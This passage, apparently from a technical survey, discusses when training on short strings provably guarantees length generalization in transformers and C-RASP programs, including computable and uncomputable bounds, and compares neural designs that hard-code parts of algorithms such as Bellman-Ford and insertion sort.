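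They also proved that such a bound exists exactly when some procedure can always decide whether two programs compute the same function. With such a procedure, one can list all programs up to the given size, find the shortest input on which each pair of differing programs gives different outputs, and take the length of the longest such input. Conversely, given a way to calculate the bound, one can compare two programs by running both on every input up to that length.

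The answer for C-RASP, the language that approximates what transformers can learn, depends on the version. In the table, $T$ limits the size of the constants in a program, and $K$ is the number of attention heads.

| Class of programs | Length of training strings that is enough |
|---|---|
| One-layer C-RASP | proportional to $T^2$ |
| Two-layer C-RASP, restricted | $T^{O(K)}$ |
| Transformers that round every number to a fixed precision | exponential in the transformer's size |
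| Two-layer C-RASP, unrestricted | no computable bound |

Chen and colleagues proved the first two bounds. Yang and colleagues showed that the restriction in the second row excludes even checking brackets up to a fixed depth.

The proof of the last row uses equations in whole numbers. For any system of such equations, one can construct a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the counts of its symbols solve the system. If the system has no solution, the program accepts nothing, so it is equivalent to one that always answers no. A general test of equivalence would therefore determine whether any given system has a solution, but mathematicians proved long ago that no procedure can do this for every system.

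*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* gives an explicit bound for the third row. It concerns transformers with softmax attention and no positional encodings, in which each token attends only to earlier ones and every operation rounds its result to a finite set of numbers $\mathbb{F}$. Suppose the trained network has $L_s$ layers and another such transformer, with no more layers, heads or dimensions, computes the correct function. Let $|\Sigma|$ be the number of different symbols and $r_{\mathbb{F}}$ a constant that depends on $\mathbb{F}$. If the two agree on every string of length up to

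$$C_1=\binom{r_{\mathbb{F}}L_s+|\Sigma|}{|\Sigma|},$$

then they agree on every string of any length. The paper also gives a second formula that is sometimes smaller.

The proof represents any disagreement between the two transformers as a simple machine that reads the string one symbol at a time. Once the machine leaves a state, it can never return to it. The machine can change state at most $C_1$ times, so if the transformers disagree on any string, they must disagree on one of length at most $C_1$.

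With two symbols and $r_{\mathbb{F}}L_s=1{,}000$, the required length $C_1$ is 501,501, and nobody could check all the strings up to that length. The same paper therefore proves a version for random samples. If the two transformers disagree on at most 1% of random strings up to about a million symbols, they disagree on fewer than 3% of random strings up to any greater length. This limits only the average rate of disagreement, so an adversarial search might still find strings on which the network fails.

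Transformers of this kind can also count only up to a fixed limit, so they can't decide for strings of every length whether a string contains more *a*s than *b*s. One-layer C-RASP can express that task, but C-RASP with two unrestricted layers is too expressive for any computable bound to exist.

### What is left for the network to learn?

The designs that come with proofs or perfect scores leave different parts of the algorithm to training.

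| System | Supplied by the designers | Learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman-Ford network (Nerem and colleagues) | Minimum over neighbours | How to combine distances and edge lengths |
| Discrete graph network (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova) | States, selection of the smallest or largest number, addition, number of steps | How states change and which operations to apply |
| Discrete insertion sort (Mylonas and Spyropoulos) | States, chain, comparisons | When to swap and how the roles move |
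| Formula transformer (Ito and colleagues) | Search for innermost brackets, stopping rule | Which symbols are brackets, what to combine, truth tables |
| Sketchpad (Mohsenvand) | Layout, movement between cells, outer loops | Outputs for 2,446 combinations |

The Bellman-Ford network generalizes, because a few small graphs determine weights that work for unseen distances. Sketchpad's model never has to generalize to a new step, because it trained on every combination that can occur. It has in effect learned a lookup table for single steps, and the surrounding code turns that table into an algorithm for numbers of any length. The training was still necessary, since the original model passed only 12 of the 2,446 cases.

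One objection is that these guarantees are easiest to obtain where they are least useful, because someone who knows the algorithm well enough to choose the states and supply every intermediate step could simply run it. Wittig and colleagues accept this for problems that classical solvers handle well, and use those problems as a controlled setting for studying what networks can learn. Nerem and colleagues hope to use their network as a component of larger systems, where finding shortest paths is only part of the task. But a proof about the component wouldn't cover the distances it received from the rest of the system.

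General language models lack the features that made these proofs possible. Their attention usually averages over many tokens, their internal values are not rounded, and each new step can depend on everything they have written so far. Researchers could restrict part of a model's work to small, isolated steps, as Sketchpad does, but the rest would still need ordinary tests. Even with certified arithmetic steps, the conversational version of Sketchpad scored 49.1% on grade-school word problems that Mohsenvand had not used during development, while the original model scored 54.9%.
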